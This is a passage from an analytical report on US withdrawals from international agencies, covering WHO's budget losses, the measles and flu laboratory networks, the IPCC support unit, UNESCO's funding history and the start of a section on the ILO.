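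The second withdrawal was most likely meant as a departure from the start. In 2025, during the notice year, the government stopped paying WHO and recalled its staff, when a negotiator might have offered to keep both in place. Washington also didn't say what concessions it wanted, as a government seeking them normally would, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., talked of building an alternative to WHO. Some contact continued. Tedros said in January 2026 that the money "can be adjusted", and AFP reported in April that he and Kennedy still spoke from time to time.

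### What the lost money did to WHO

The Secretariat had first proposed a base budget of $5.3 billion for 2026–27. In February 2025 the Executive Board proposed reducing it to $4.9 billion, and in May the Assembly approved $4.2 billion, 21 percent below the original proposal. The reduction from WHO's previous spending was smaller, because the $5.3 billion was only a plan.

WHO then lost 2,371 of the 9,401 people it employed at the start of 2025, about a quarter, through layoffs and voluntary departures. It merged 76 headquarters departments into 34 and abolished about 1,280 posts. Tedros said that WHO had halved its senior management. These figures come from 林 (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk that takes them from Reuters and a South Korean newspaper.

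Fewer figures are available on programs than on staffing. Swissinfo's *How will layoffs at WHO impact the fight against air pollution?* names air pollution as one area at risk. Laboratory networks that relied on US money lost that funding. The Executive Board also slowed its approval of new work in February 2025 while it considered the costs, according to Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Withdraws from WHO, Executive Board Pauses Approval of New Resolutions*. These accounts don't provide a full list of the work WHO stopped. The staffing figures are a better guide to the damage, although they don't show which countries or diseases were most affected.

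The United States had given WHO two kinds of money, and losing each had a different effect.

| Period | US dues | US voluntary money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | $219 million | about $1,065 million | $1,284 million |
| 2024–25, as planned | $260.6 million (unpaid) | $490.3 million (payment unconfirmed) | $750.9 million |
| 2026–27, had the United States stayed | about $311 million | unknown | unknown |

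The $311 million in dues for 2026–27 equals about 28 percent of the $1.1 billion that WHO removed from its proposed budget. The rest reflects voluntary money that WHO no longer expected from the United States and from other governments that were also cutting aid. Published figures don't separate the American share of that money from the others, so the whole cut can't be attributed to the American exit.

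When voluntary money stops, the project it paid for shrinks or ends, but the loss of dues can affect any part of the agency, because WHO uses them to pay for work that donors have not funded. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* reports that at the end of March 2025 the base budget was 96 percent funded, counting expected income, but WHO was $317 million short for that year's salaries. Members had paid less of their dues than usual, and the money that replaced them was too tightly earmarked to pay for existing staff. The missing US dues equaled about four-fifths of the shortfall, though other late payers probably added to it.

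WHO's members had early warning from the 2020 notice, but only the first of their planned dues increases was in effect when the second notice came.

### China, Argentina and other members

By January 2026 WHO had raised three-quarters of its reduced budget and still needed $1.05 billion. Tedros called the finances stable. Surie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute agreed that WHO had found most of the money it needed but said the situation was "still fragile", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises*.

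China made the largest public offer. Its vice premier, Liu Guozhong, told the Assembly in May 2025 that China would provide another $500 million over five years. Chinese diplomats later said that the sum included dues as well as support for projects. China's dues rose by $50.2 million between 2025 and 2026 because of the new scale and the general increase. That rise comes to about $251 million over five years, half of the pledge, and China would have owed it anyway. If the pledge counts only the rise in dues, the other half would be about $50 million a year in new money, less than a tenth of what the United States used to give voluntarily. If it counts all of China's dues, it would include no new money, because China will owe about $689 million over the five years.

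There is little sign so far that China has paid its pledge. 林 reported in Newtalk in October 2026 that WHO's list of pledges gave amounts for Switzerland, Sweden and Qatar but listed China's as still to be confirmed, and that no public database showed a payment 17 months after the announcement. Newtalk's coverage is openly hostile to Beijing, but other reporting is consistent with this account. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) found that China had become the largest payer of dues but that its voluntary contributions were still low in 2025. China has also nominated a candidate, Song Li, for Director-General.

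Argentina is the only state that has followed the United States. It gave notice in March 2025 and says it left a year later. Since it never reserved a right to leave, it relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases allows withdrawal from a treaty that has no exit clause. Tedros rejected that argument. The Executive Board nevertheless sent the Assembly a draft that would have recognized the exit, and Paraguay pressed for its adoption in May 2026. A group led by Norway resisted. As a compromise, the Assembly noted Argentina's message and decided that no further action was desirable for now (Sassmannshausen 2026, *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina’s Withdrawal From WHO*).

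Argentina's exit costs WHO little, because its 2026 dues were only $3.4 million. Argentina has kept its membership in the Pan American Health Organization, through which it buys vaccines. Think Global Health's *Argentina, the WHO, and an Exit Door That Doesn't Exist* warns that other governments short of money may copy this arrangement, and describes the confusion it caused in early 2026. Passengers on a cruise ship from an Argentine port fell ill with hantavirus, and it was unclear which of the two organizations Argentina had to notify. Israel told the Executive Board that it too faced public pressure to leave, but it has remained a member.

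### Agreements with single countries

The US government says it can get what it needs by dealing with other countries directly. By late January 2026 it had signed about 15 health agreements, mostly with African governments, worth an estimated $16 billion, according to Fletcher. That is far more than the United States ever gave WHO in a two-year budget period, but it doesn't measure how much of WHO's work the agreements replace. The administration had also closed USAID, the main US aid agency, and the agreements probably take over more of USAID's work than of WHO's.

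Mihir Mankad, a Doctors Without Borders official, objects to the terms of US health aid. He says in CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* that State Department officials have told countries they must agree to a minerals deal to get it. If he is right, bilateral aid now puts the kind of pressure on poorer governments that earmarked funding puts on agencies, and these governments have no governing body to share it with.

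Information about outbreaks is harder to replace than money. When the exit took effect, US officials admitted that they had not decided how to replace lost access to other countries' data. Gostin doubts that the United States can reach agreements with more than a couple of dozen countries, and he thinks China, where many new viruses first appear, is unlikely to sign one. Even Brett Schaefer of the American Enterprise Institute, who defends the withdrawal, wants the United States to keep using WHO's system for spotting possible epidemics, because building another would be very difficult.

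WHO has so far been reluctant to exclude the United States. It let US scientists join its 2025 meeting on the next season's flu vaccine after the United States had given notice of withdrawal, and in January 2026 US officials were discussing whether to send scientists again. If US scientists keep taking part, the United States may keep some of the benefits of membership without paying for them, though it will have no vote on how WHO runs this work.

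## Laboratories and scientific units paid for by one government

The United States also gave WHO laboratory work, training and testing materials, much of which never appeared in WHO's budget. A government's share of an agency's budget can therefore differ widely from the share of the agency's work that would stop or get worse without that government. WHO's measles laboratories, its system for choosing flu vaccines and the UN's climate panel all relied on American support when the second Trump administration took office.

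### The measles and rubella laboratories

Doctors can mistake the fever and rash of measles for scarlet fever or roseola, so in much of the world they send a blood sample to a laboratory. A positive result often leads to a vaccination campaign in the area. The laboratory can also read the virus's genes, which helps to show where an outbreak came from. *Progress towards measles elimination* (Antoni, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network, a group of 745 laboratories that WHO coordinates. In 2024 the laboratories received 558,235 samples, 27 percent more than the year before, and tested 502,883 of them.

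Countries also need negative test results to show that they have eliminated measles. WHO's regional commissions accept that a country has done so only after 36 months without continuous local spread, and only if its surveillance was good enough to have detected any. One measure of good surveillance is that a country investigates and rules out at least two suspected cases per 100,000 people each year. A country that stops testing can't prove that it is free of measles, even if it records no cases.

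WHO set up the Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network in 2000 on the model of its polio laboratories (Mulders, *Chapter 2. The Global Measles and Rubella Laboratory Network*, 2021). It grew from 88 laboratories in 2001 to almost 700 by 2012. The CDC funded it from the start (Michigan Public, *The Global Measles Laboratory is 'under severe threat of collapse'*, 2025). The sum was small and arrived every year, so WHO probably had little reason to look for a second donor.

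#### How much the United States paid

In early 2025 the network relied entirely on about $8 million a year from the United States, according to Bloomberg's *As Measles Cases Surge in Texas, WHO’s Global Control Program Risks Collapse*. But that is less than $11,000 for each of its 745 laboratories, too little to run a laboratory anywhere. A WHO spokesperson told Michigan Public that the budget was low because some laboratories in rich countries supplied their own buildings and staff. The American money must have paid for shared costs and support to poorer countries, while other governments paid for much of the testing.

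The United States also gave $5 million a year for measles specialists in Geneva, in WHO's regional offices and in affected countries. The WHO Foundation (2025), a charity that raises private money for WHO, estimated that the network and the wider measles program need $22 million a year. The two American payments total $13 million, or 59 percent of that. This may explain why the foundation calls the CDC one of the network's largest funders, while Bloomberg treats it as the only one.

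The network cost WHO $8 million, less than half a percent of one year's base budget for 2026–27. But Bloomberg describes it as WHO's largest laboratory network, and its laboratories have helped to detect COVID-19, mpox, yellow fever and Ebola.

Kate O'Brien, who directs WHO's vaccine department, credited the United States with technical support as well as money (Emanuel 2025, *U.S. cuts funding for global network testing for measles as cases grow*). The CDC's laboratory in Atlanta is one of three at the top of the global measles testing network. Along with those in London and Tokyo, it helps the other laboratories with methods and difficult samples. Since 2022 the CDC has trained 230 laboratory workers from 60 countries in 18 workshops (CDC, *Accelerating Measles and Rubella Testing in 120 Countries*). The CDC also taught senior scientists from the network to train others.

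#### The cut and its replacement

The Trump administration cut the network's funding in early 2025. The CDC told NPR that the decision followed from the president's order to leave WHO, and that the United States was no longer helping support measles laboratories abroad. The administration appears to have demanded nothing of the laboratories, so WHO could not have regained the money by making a concession.

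WHO asked other countries and organizations to help pay for this work. In May 2025 the WHO Foundation appealed for $3.6 million to keep 20 priority laboratories working and to support the measles response in 22 high-risk African countries. The ELMA Vaccines and Immunization Foundation, a charity that works mainly in Africa, offered to match gifts of up to $2 million. The appeal had raised $2 million by the end of the year, according to the WHO Foundation's *Disease Detection*. ELMA gave $1 million of this, matching the combined gifts of the Skoll Foundation, Delta Philanthropies and individuals.

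The $2 million is a one-time payment equal to a quarter of the annual American payment to the network. Even a sum that O'Brien called "an incredible deal" was hard to replace in 2025, because other governments were also cutting aid. WHO now wants countries to pay for more of this work themselves, but the countries that most need outside help are the least able to pay.

Accounts of the damage differ. The WHO Foundation says its donors' money kept testing, sample transport and emergency coordination uninterrupted. Antoni and colleagues, most of whom work for WHO, wrote in November 2025 of "significant disruption" to the network, and the Measles & Rubella Partnership's *Measles Cases Surge as Immunization Coverage Stalls and Funding Falls* describes the laboratories as strained. The foundation's money went mainly to Africa, so both accounts could be true. But the foundation was also reporting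 on the success of its own appeal, and WHO was trying to attract donors.

Measles deaths fell from an estimated 95,000 in 2024 to 72,000 in 2025, the lowest number on record, according to WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026), although in March 2025 O'Brien had expected "many, many more deaths". Infections also fell, from about 11 million to nearly 10 million. Fifty-nine countries had large or disruptive outbreaks, the same number as the year before, including 11 that had previously been free of measles, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026).

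These figures count against the forecast, at least for the first year, but they are weak evidence that the cut did no harm. WHO's estimates come from a model that uses the cases countries report, and a country that tests less may report fewer. Vaccination also has a more direct effect on deaths than testing does. The number of samples tested in 2025 and how long the results took would better measure the damage.

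The United States also took a risk by cutting the money. William Moss of Johns Hopkins University told Michigan Public that every American measles outbreak now begins with a case from abroad, so late detection elsewhere makes outbreaks at home more likely. The CDC kept funding its own measles laboratories, but they can't detect outbreaks in countries that have stopped sending samples.

### The flu vaccine centers

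WHO has run an influenza surveillance system since 1952. National laboratories in more than 120 countries collect samples from patients and send some of the viruses to a WHO collaborating center, an institute that WHO designates to do specialized work. Five centers, in Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo, do most of the seasonal flu analysis. They sequence the viruses and test whether antibodies against the current vaccine strains still recognize them, usually with serum from infected ferrets. WHO's advisers choose the vaccine strains in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one, because manufacturers need about six months to make the vaccine.

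The CDC pays for the Atlanta center from its own budget, so the center's work hardly shows in WHO's accounts. If Atlanta stopped, WHO's budget would barely change, but WHO would lose one of five centers. It would probably lose more than a fifth of the work, because Atlanta analyzes many of the viruses from the Americas and supplies testing materials to national laboratories elsewhere.

In the same week that CDC scientists took part in WHO's February 2025 meeting, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) canceled a March meeting of its outside advisers on flu vaccines. In mid-March the FDA recommended the same strains as WHO, so the United States was still relying on a process it had decided to stop funding.

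The supply of viruses matters more than whether American scientists keep attending these meetings. The other four centers use similar methods, and their scientists could choose strains without the Americans. They could also take over some of Atlanta's samples, but it might take months for national laboratories to get new shipping arrangements and import permits and for the centers to add staff and animals. Establishing a fifth center of the same standard would take much longer, since WHO designated the newest of the five, Beijing, only in 2010.

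The choice of strains could get worse without any visible failure. The advisers would still announce a vaccine every February, but they would have seen fewer viruses, and a poor match might not become apparent until the following winter. Even then it would be hard to tell whether the missing center was the cause, because the flu virus often changes after the February meeting.

### The climate panel's support unit

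The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments. Unpaid scientists write its reports in three working groups. Each group has a technical support unit, a small office with paid staff that organizes meetings, tracks review comments and helps edit the drafts. By custom, the government of one of the group's two co-chairs, usually the co-chair from a richer country, pays for the unit.

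In 2023 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change elected Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, and Joy Jacqueline Pereira of Malaysia to lead Working Group III, which covers ways of cutting emissions. The United States agreed to fund the group's technical support unit. In February 2025, shortly before the panel met in Hangzhou, the Trump administration stopped Calvin from attending, and NASA ended the contract that paid for the unit's staff.

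The panel still agreed on outlines for all three groups' reports in Hangzhou. It chose the authors that summer, and they first met near Paris in December 2025. American universities organized their own author nominations, which governments normally do. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC and 65 other international bodies. The order removed the government from the sessions that approve the reports, but American scientists don't need their government's membership to serve as authors.

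Support units cost little compared with the unpaid time of hundreds of authors, and their funding is separate from the trust fund that pays for the panel's other expenses. If one of the three units is lost, the authors can keep writing, but coordination is slower. The work is also easier to move than a laboratory. Working Group III's unit was in the Netherlands, then Germany, then Britain for its three previous reports, and each new host hired new staff. Those moves were planned and took place between reports, when no drafts were in progress. If a government stops paying in the middle of a report, the unit has to move while drafts are in progress, and the panel loses the departing staff's knowledge of the schedule and the authors.

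### Share of the budget and share of the function

| Body | US share of the budget | US share of the function | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles and rubella network | Most or all of the network's shared costs, but under 0.5% of WHO's base budget | One of three top laboratories and much of the training; other countries do most of the tests | Donors replaced a quarter of the yearly sum in 2025 |
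| Influenza centers | Close to zero in WHO's accounts | One of five centers for seasonal flu | Probably months to redirect samples, and years to build an equal center |
| IPCC Working Group III | The whole support unit, by custom; none of this passes through the panel's trust fund | Office support for one of three working groups | Perhaps a year, judging from earlier moves |

The replacement times are rough, and those for influenza and the IPCC are estimates, but they suggest that a government's share of the budget is a poor guide to how much harm its departure would do. Suppose an agency pays twenty laboratories $500,000 each to test samples, and one government pays $200,000, about 2 percent of the total, for another laboratory that makes the reference material the twenty use to check their equipment. If that government leaves, the twenty laboratories can keep working until their stocks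 of the material run out, but after that nobody can be sure that their results agree.

An agency that loses its only funder can accept money from anyone else, spend its reserves or shrink. If it loses its only supplier of a skill, it has to find people who can already do the work or train new ones, and money only shortens the wait. Trained people are the hardest to replace, but their loss is delayed. The 230 workers the CDC trained kept their skills when the funding ended, and the network will lose those skills as they retire or change jobs. Reference materials run out sooner, but an agency can stockpile them. Access to data and samples can end in a day, and money can't restore it if a government refuses to share.

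The measles case doesn't cleanly separate these effects, because the United States withdrew its money and much of its help at the same time. But it does show that money can be slow to replace. In principle any donor could have paid the $8 million, yet a year of appeals raised only a quarter of it. The sole funder of a small, obscure program may be almost as hard to replace as a sole supplier of skill.

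Governments that supply expertise also depend on other members. The CDC in Atlanta can't track the flu virus without samples from abroad, and American vaccine makers need to know what is spreading in other countries. This probably gives the US government a reason to keep its flu scientists in WHO's system, if the officials who decide give it weight. The same reasoning applied to measles, but it didn't save the measles laboratories.

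## UNESCO: three United States withdrawals and the 2011 funding cut-off

The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO twice, and its third withdrawal takes effect on December 31, 2026. UNESCO's work ranges from literacy and tsunami warnings to the World Heritage List. It has depended on the United States mainly for dues, and much less for laboratories or trained staff. Its history therefore shows fairly clearly what happens when the largest payer of dues stops paying.

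### The terms Congress set in 1974

In 1974 UNESCO's General Conference, where every member has one vote, adopted three resolutions condemning Israel. Congress then barred payments to UNESCO until the president certified that its policies matched its educational, scientific and cultural purposes, and that it had taken concrete steps to correct its political actions. McHugh's briefing for Congress, *UNESCO Membership* (2003), describes how the dispute ended. In 1976 Congress paid $3.5 million, the minimum that would preserve the US vote. That year the General Conference let Israel into UNESCO's European group, ending its isolation, but kept two other resolutions against it in force. President Gerald Ford certified that UNESCO had met the terms, and by 1978 Congress had appropriated the rest of what the United States owed.

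UNESCO thus recovered its dues in return for a partial concession. It could do so because Congress had worded its terms loosely and let the president decide whether UNESCO had met them. The laws that stopped American payments in 2011 were worded strictly and did not give the president that discretion.

### The 1984 withdrawal

The Reagan administration gave notice of withdrawal on December 28, 1983, citing politics, budget growth and bad management. The political complaint was largely about the press. Developing countries had argued since the early 1970s that a few rich countries supplied most of the world's news and covered poorer countries badly, and they called for a "new world information and communications order". Many Western governments agreed that coverage was unbalanced but feared the proposed remedies, which included licensing journalists and making states responsible for what their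 media did abroad. Congress had already passed a law that would have ended US dues if UNESCO adopted the licensing plan, but UNESCO never did.

In 1982 UNESCO's members voted for real budget growth of 4 to 6 percent. According to the State Department, the countries that opposed the increase or abstained paid 85 percent of the dues. A year later the General Conference adopted a two-year budget of $374.4 million by 126 votes to 1, with only the United States opposed. The United States and five allies had wanted $360.6 million. The difference would have cost the United States, which paid 25 percent of dues, about $3.5 million over two years, so the dispute was probably more about who controlled the budget than about the amount.

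The complaint about management had the best evidence. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow of Senegal, the Director-General, made most of the important decisions himself, as well as many routine ones. In a staff survey, only 3 percent of employees thought UNESCO based promotions on merit. The Heritage Foundation's *Not the Time for the United States To Rejoin UNESCO* reports that M'Bow appointed his wife's cousin as personnel director.

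UNESCO made some changes during the notice year. M'Bow let an American subordinate appoint staff up to a certain grade and set up five working groups on programs, budgeting and management. The Executive Board, a smaller group of members that meets between General Conferences, recommended a budget without growth for 1986–87. The State Department called the changes inadequate, partly because an amendment left room for 2 percent growth, and refused to delay the exit by a year. UNESCO officials said Washington had decided the outcome in advance, according to *UNESCO pullout intent is reform* (Kroeger, 1984). If they were right, further concessions would not have prevented the withdrawal.

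Britain gave notice in December 1984. Its letter was more useful to a negotiator because it acknowledged that UNESCO had made progress and named nine areas where further reform could change the decision. But Britain also left at the end of 1985, as did Singapore.

GAO's *UNESCO* (1992), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the regular budget shrank by 14.3 percent a year in real terms for 1986–87, after the US withdrawal. If that rate applied to both years, the budget fell by about 27 percent in total, slightly more than the share the United States had paid. The remaining members therefore seem to have cut UNESCO's work instead of replacing the lost dues.

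### Whether leaving produced the reforms

Very little management reform took place until members elected a new Director-General, Federico Mayor of Spain, in November 1987, almost three years after the United States left. The GAO reviewers found real changes under Mayor. He delegated personnel decisions, and the officials he had authorized made 102 of the 104 decisions in a sample. UNESCO reduced the number of its activities from 2,041 in 1988–89 to 1,354 in 1990–91 and began to appraise staff on their performance. Other problems persisted. About 73 percent of the staff still worked in Paris, and UNESCO had evaluated the impact of only 8 percent of its activities.

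The delay makes it less likely that the withdrawal was a direct cause, but the withdrawal may have had an effect by influencing the choice of Director-General. A panel set up by the State Department to monitor reform concluded that M'Bow would not make significant changes, and members did not give him a third term. The loss of a quarter of UNESCO's dues probably hurt his chances, although he had already served two terms and had many critics among the members that stayed.

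The dispute over the press faded as the Cold War ended, and American dues had little to do with it. In 1988, shortly before the Cold War ended, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said his own country was responsible for an "exaggerated ideological approach" at UNESCO.

The strongest evidence that the American withdrawal encouraged reform is that UNESCO wanted the United States back. In 1991 it invited GAO, which had no authority over it, to inspect its files and interview about 200 of its employees. Koichiro Matsuura, who became Director-General in 1999, said that UNESCO had to become universal again. He cut staff by 25 percent and abolished half of the high-level posts, and the White House cited these reforms when it announced the American return.

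The withdrawal probably made UNESCO's reforms deeper than they would otherwise have been, but the reforms did not determine when the United States came back. The State Department was satisfied and recommended rejoining in 1993, yet the United States stayed away for about ten more years. President Bill Clinton wrote in 1995 that UNESCO had taken great strides, but that the US budget left no room for membership. George W. Bush announced the return in September 2002, in the speech in which he asked the UN for support over Iraq.

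The United States had no large debt to pay when it rejoined in October 2003, because UNESCO had accepted a reduced final payment of $25.4 million as settlement in the 1980s. The administration asked Congress for $71.4 million to cover the first 15 months of dues, at a reduced share of 22 percent, and a $5.5 million payment into the working capital fund. Other members elected the United States to the Executive Board nine days after it rejoined.

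While outside UNESCO, the United States still funded the parts of it that it liked. It gave UNESCO about $4 million in 1990–91, mostly for science. When it left, it had also planned to route $47 million through 18 other organizations. In effect, it had replaced its dues with earmarked money. American scientific and educational groups still wanted the country to rejoin and complained that the substitute programs received too little.

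### The laws that stopped payment in 2011

On October 31, 2011, UNESCO's members admitted Palestine. Two laws that Congress had passed in the 1990s then ended US funding. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2017) sets out their terms. One bars money for any UN body that admits the Palestine Liberation Organization as a member. The other bars money for any UN body that gives full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognized attributes of statehood.

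President Barack Obama opposed Palestine's admission but wanted to keep funding UNESCO. He requested nearly $80 million for it in each of his next two budgets and asked Congress for power to waive the laws. Congress refused both times, partly because opponents argued that a waiver would give Palestine a "green light" to join other UN agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Educational, Scientific, and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* (2014).

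A threat can win a concession if the other side can still avoid the penalty and someone has the power to lift it. UNESCO's members could have avoided the cut by refusing to admit Palestine. Once they had admitted it, only reversing that decision would clearly have satisfied the US laws, and no large group of members was likely to support that. UNESCO's Secretariat could offer reforms, budget cuts or more American staff, but the US president had no authority to restore funding in return. *UNESCO leader appeals for US to resume funding*, in the newsletter AAPA, quoted the Director-General, Irina Bokova of Bulgaria, as saying it was "unfair that UNESCO is caught in the Middle East conflict".

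Legislators may have wanted this rigidity, because a penalty that no president can soften is easier to believe. It still failed to deter UNESCO's members, perhaps because it fell on UNESCO's staff and programs rather than on the governments that voted to admit Palestine. The laws may have had more effect on later decisions at other agencies, whose members had seen UNESCO lose its US funding.

#### The gap and the emergency fund

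The United States stopped paying about $80 million a year, 22 percent of the regular budget. UNESCO had already budgeted for that money in 2011 and was $65 million short before the year ended. Bokova halted some activities and asked members to pay their 2012 dues early. She also asked them to raise the reserve fund from $30 million to $65 million, according to Devex's *UNESCO struggles to address major funding shortfall*. By the end of January 2012, UNESCO had received $88.4 million of that year's dues, compared with $21 million by the same point in 2010, according to an opinion article on Israel National News that was hostile to Bokova. The early dues helped with cash for a few months but did not increase the year's income.

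According to the same article, UNESCO's first round of savings cut activities by $21.7 million, or 8 percent, and staff costs by $9.5 million, or 2 percent. If those figures are right, UNESCO protected its payroll at first and took most of the savings from programs. Staffing fell later, mainly because UNESCO did not fill empty jobs. Bokova told the travel news site Skift that it had left 336 jobs unfilled, about 15 percent of its workforce, and had canceled projects.

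Bokova also opened an emergency fund intended for core activities. Erlanger (2012) reported in the New York Times that she had secured pledges of about $70 million, against $144 million in unpaid US dues. Saudi Arabia and Qatar promised $20 million each, and Norway promised $20 million over two years, so three governments pledged most of the replacement money. Gabon promised $2 million, and Denmark, Sweden, Algeria, Indonesia and Turkey also gave. Skift reported that UNESCO could allocate the fund as it wished, but AAPA reported that the largest emergency contributions came "with various conditions". Even in a crisis, donors were unwilling to replace dues entirely with unrestricted money. Bokova herself said that voluntary gifts were not a long-term solution.

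In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in the General Conference but kept its seat on the Executive Board. Its term should have ended in 2015, but it was still on the board in 2017, so other members must have re-elected it even though it had paid nothing for four years. They evidently wanted to keep the United States involved.

### Leaving in 2018 and returning in 2023

The first Trump administration gave notice in October 2017 and withdrew the United States from UNESCO at the end of 2018. Israel left too. The administration cited mounting arrears, the need for fundamental reform and "continuing anti-Israel bias". Three months before the notice, UNESCO had listed the Old City of Hebron as a World Heritage site and associated it with Palestine, which angered US officials. The arrears had passed $550 million and were growing by about $80 million a year, and leaving stopped the growth.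 But the administration could not use the exit to put financial pressure on UNESCO, which had already gone six years without American dues.

Audrey Azoulay of France, who became Director-General in late 2017, reorganized UNESCO, looked for new donors, and worked on the disputes that had angered Washington. By June 2023, she said, resolutions on Jerusalem's religious sites, once bitterly disputed, were passing with the agreement of Israelis and Palestinians, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *UNESCO member states set to give green light to US return*. This was a real concession to American complaints, but Palestine remained a member.

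In December 2022 Congress changed the law to let the president waive the funding ban if he reported that rejoining would help to counter Chinese influence or promote other national interests. According to the Jerusalem Post, the waiver would end if the Palestinians gained full membership of the UN or another specialized agency without first reaching a two-state agreement with Israel. Congress thus allowed the penalty for the 2011 vote to be lifted while keeping the threat against similar votes elsewhere. The pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC took no position on the waiver but lobbied for this condition, according to Jewish Insider's *House Appropriations bill opens door for UNESCO reentry* (2022).

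The State Department made the required finding in May 2023 and sent UNESCO a funding plan, which its members considered before the United States rejoined in July. The United States owed $612 million for 2011 to 2018, when it was a member but did not pay, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Questions Biden Administration’s Decision to Rejoin UNESCO*. Press accounts put the debt at $616 million. The committee's Republican chairman, Michael McCaul, complained that the State Department and UNESCO had earlier said the United States would not have to pay the full amount. New dues would add more than $75 million a year. The Biden administration began to pay the debt, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time* (2025).

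Because of the 2011 cut-off, UNESCO lost years of dues and 336 jobs, and the United States lost its vote. UNESCO did not reverse the decision that had triggered the cut-off, which was to admit Palestine as a member, and the United States eventually agreed to pay the dues it had withheld.

### The third notice

On July 22, 2025, the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again. It objected to Palestine's membership and to what it called UNESCO's "divisive social and cultural causes". It also described the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030, as a "globalist, ideological agenda", according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*. A White House spokeswoman added that UNESCO was biased towards China. As with the WHO order six months earlier, these objections did not amount to terms for staying.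 UNESCO could not drop the development goals, which the whole UN had adopted, or easily expel a member.

Azoulay replied that Washington's reasons were the same as in 2017, even though political tensions had eased. That was true of the complaints about Israel and Palestine, but those about development goals and culture were new. The American Jewish Committee criticized the decision to withdraw because UNESCO is the only UN body with an explicit mandate to fight antisemitism and promote Holocaust education. The World Jewish Congress praised the effort to address bias against Israel but said it would keep working with UNESCO's experts.

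The administration has shown no sign of taking back the notice. In September 2026 it also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group and was weighing further exits, according to the Associated Press's *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

### From 22 percent to 8 percent

Azoulay said UNESCO had prepared for the exit. In her statement, which the Chinese news site ifeng reprinted (Azoulay, *关于美国退出联合国教科文组织的声明*), she put the American share at 8 percent of UNESCO's total budget. She also said that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018 and that she was not considering layoffs.

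The older figure of 22 percent is the US share of dues, while the 8 percent is its share of UNESCO's total funding. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* (2025) estimates the US contribution for 2025 at $75 million, close to what the United States was due to pay in 2011. If that is 22 percent of dues and 8 percent of total funding, UNESCO collects roughly $340 million in dues and $600 million from other sources each year. The GAO review also separates dues from other funding for 1992–93, when the United States was not a member, so the first row below shows what a member paying 22 percent of dues would have supplied.

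| Year | Dues, per year | Other money, per year | Share of the total from a member paying 22% of dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–93 | $223 million | $138 million | 14% |
| 2025 (estimated) | $340 million | $600 million | 8% |

On a like-for-like basis, the American share has fallen by much less than the drop from 22 to 8 percent suggests. It fell because voluntary contributions grew relative to dues. That growth does little to protect the part of the budget that members allocate together. When the United States leaves, UNESCO will lose 8 percent of its income but 22 percent of its dues, unless the other members pay more. According to Sada El-Balad's *رئيس الوزراء*, Azoulay's successor, Khaled El-Enany of Egypt, has since won approval for a restructuring, so her remark about layoffs may no longer hold.

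Diversification can leave an agency dependent on a few new donors instead of one. In 2012, three governments together promised most of UNESCO's emergency money, a far larger share than the United States had ever held of its dues. UNESCO's recent project money seems more scattered. In August 2026 El-Enany announced $1 million for schools in Lebanon from the Global Partnership for Education, an international fund, and said that Norway and two foundations had brought the money for the country's libraries to $650,000, according to Arab News' *UNESCO’s chief reaffirms support for Lebanon during first official visit*. All of these donors earmarked their gifts, but no donor of that size could threaten UNESCO by leaving.

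China is the donor most likely to replace the United States. Cottiero and Haggard (2025) write in *Here We Go Again* that by 2020 it was the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget and was increasing its voluntary contributions. It earmarked money for education projects in Africa with Chinese institutions, heritage sites in China, and Silk Road projects that complement its Belt and Road investment program. Cottiero and Haggard also report that in February 2025 UNESCO removed a Uyghur linguist from a conference's speaker list after he criticized China's treatment of Uyghurs. They blame Chinese interference, but the incident doesn't show that China's funding was the reason, since China has other ways to press UNESCO as a member.

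On balance, UNESCO is less vulnerable to any one government's departure than it was in 2011. The new money that made this possible also reduced members' control over UNESCO's work, because donors earmarked most of it. The American absence also helped China gain influence there. Congress cited that influence when it allowed the United States to return, and the White House cited it again when it decided to leave.

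## Withdrawal notices to the International Labour Organization and the Universal Postal Union

People who think that a threat to leave can change an international agency usually cite the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the Universal Postal Union (UPU). The United States gave notice to the ILO in 1975, left in 1977, and returned in 1980 after the ILO had met some of its complaints. It gave notice to the UPU in 2018 but stayed, because within a year the members changed the postal rates it objected to. The UPU case supports the claim well. The ILO case supports it only in part, because the notice did not bring enough change to keep the United States from leaving, and it is hard to tell how much the exit achieved.

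### The 1975 notice to the ILO

The ILO sets international labor standards and monitors whether the countries that accept them comply. Each member state sends two government delegates, one worker delegate and one employer delegate to the yearly International Labour Conference, and each delegate votes separately. This system assumes that unions and employers are independent of their governments, but in the Soviet bloc and many newer member states they were not.

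In 1970 the ILO's Director-General, Wilfred Jenks, appointed a Soviet citizen as one of his assistants. George Meany, the head of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, testified against funding the ILO, and Congress then withheld half of the US dues for 1970 and all of them for 1971. This pressure seems to have had some effect. Allen (1985), in *UNESCO and the ILO*, reports that a Mexican candidate backed by the United States defeated a Soviet one for the chair of the Governing Body, which runs the ILO between conferences, and that political debates unrelated to labor became less common.

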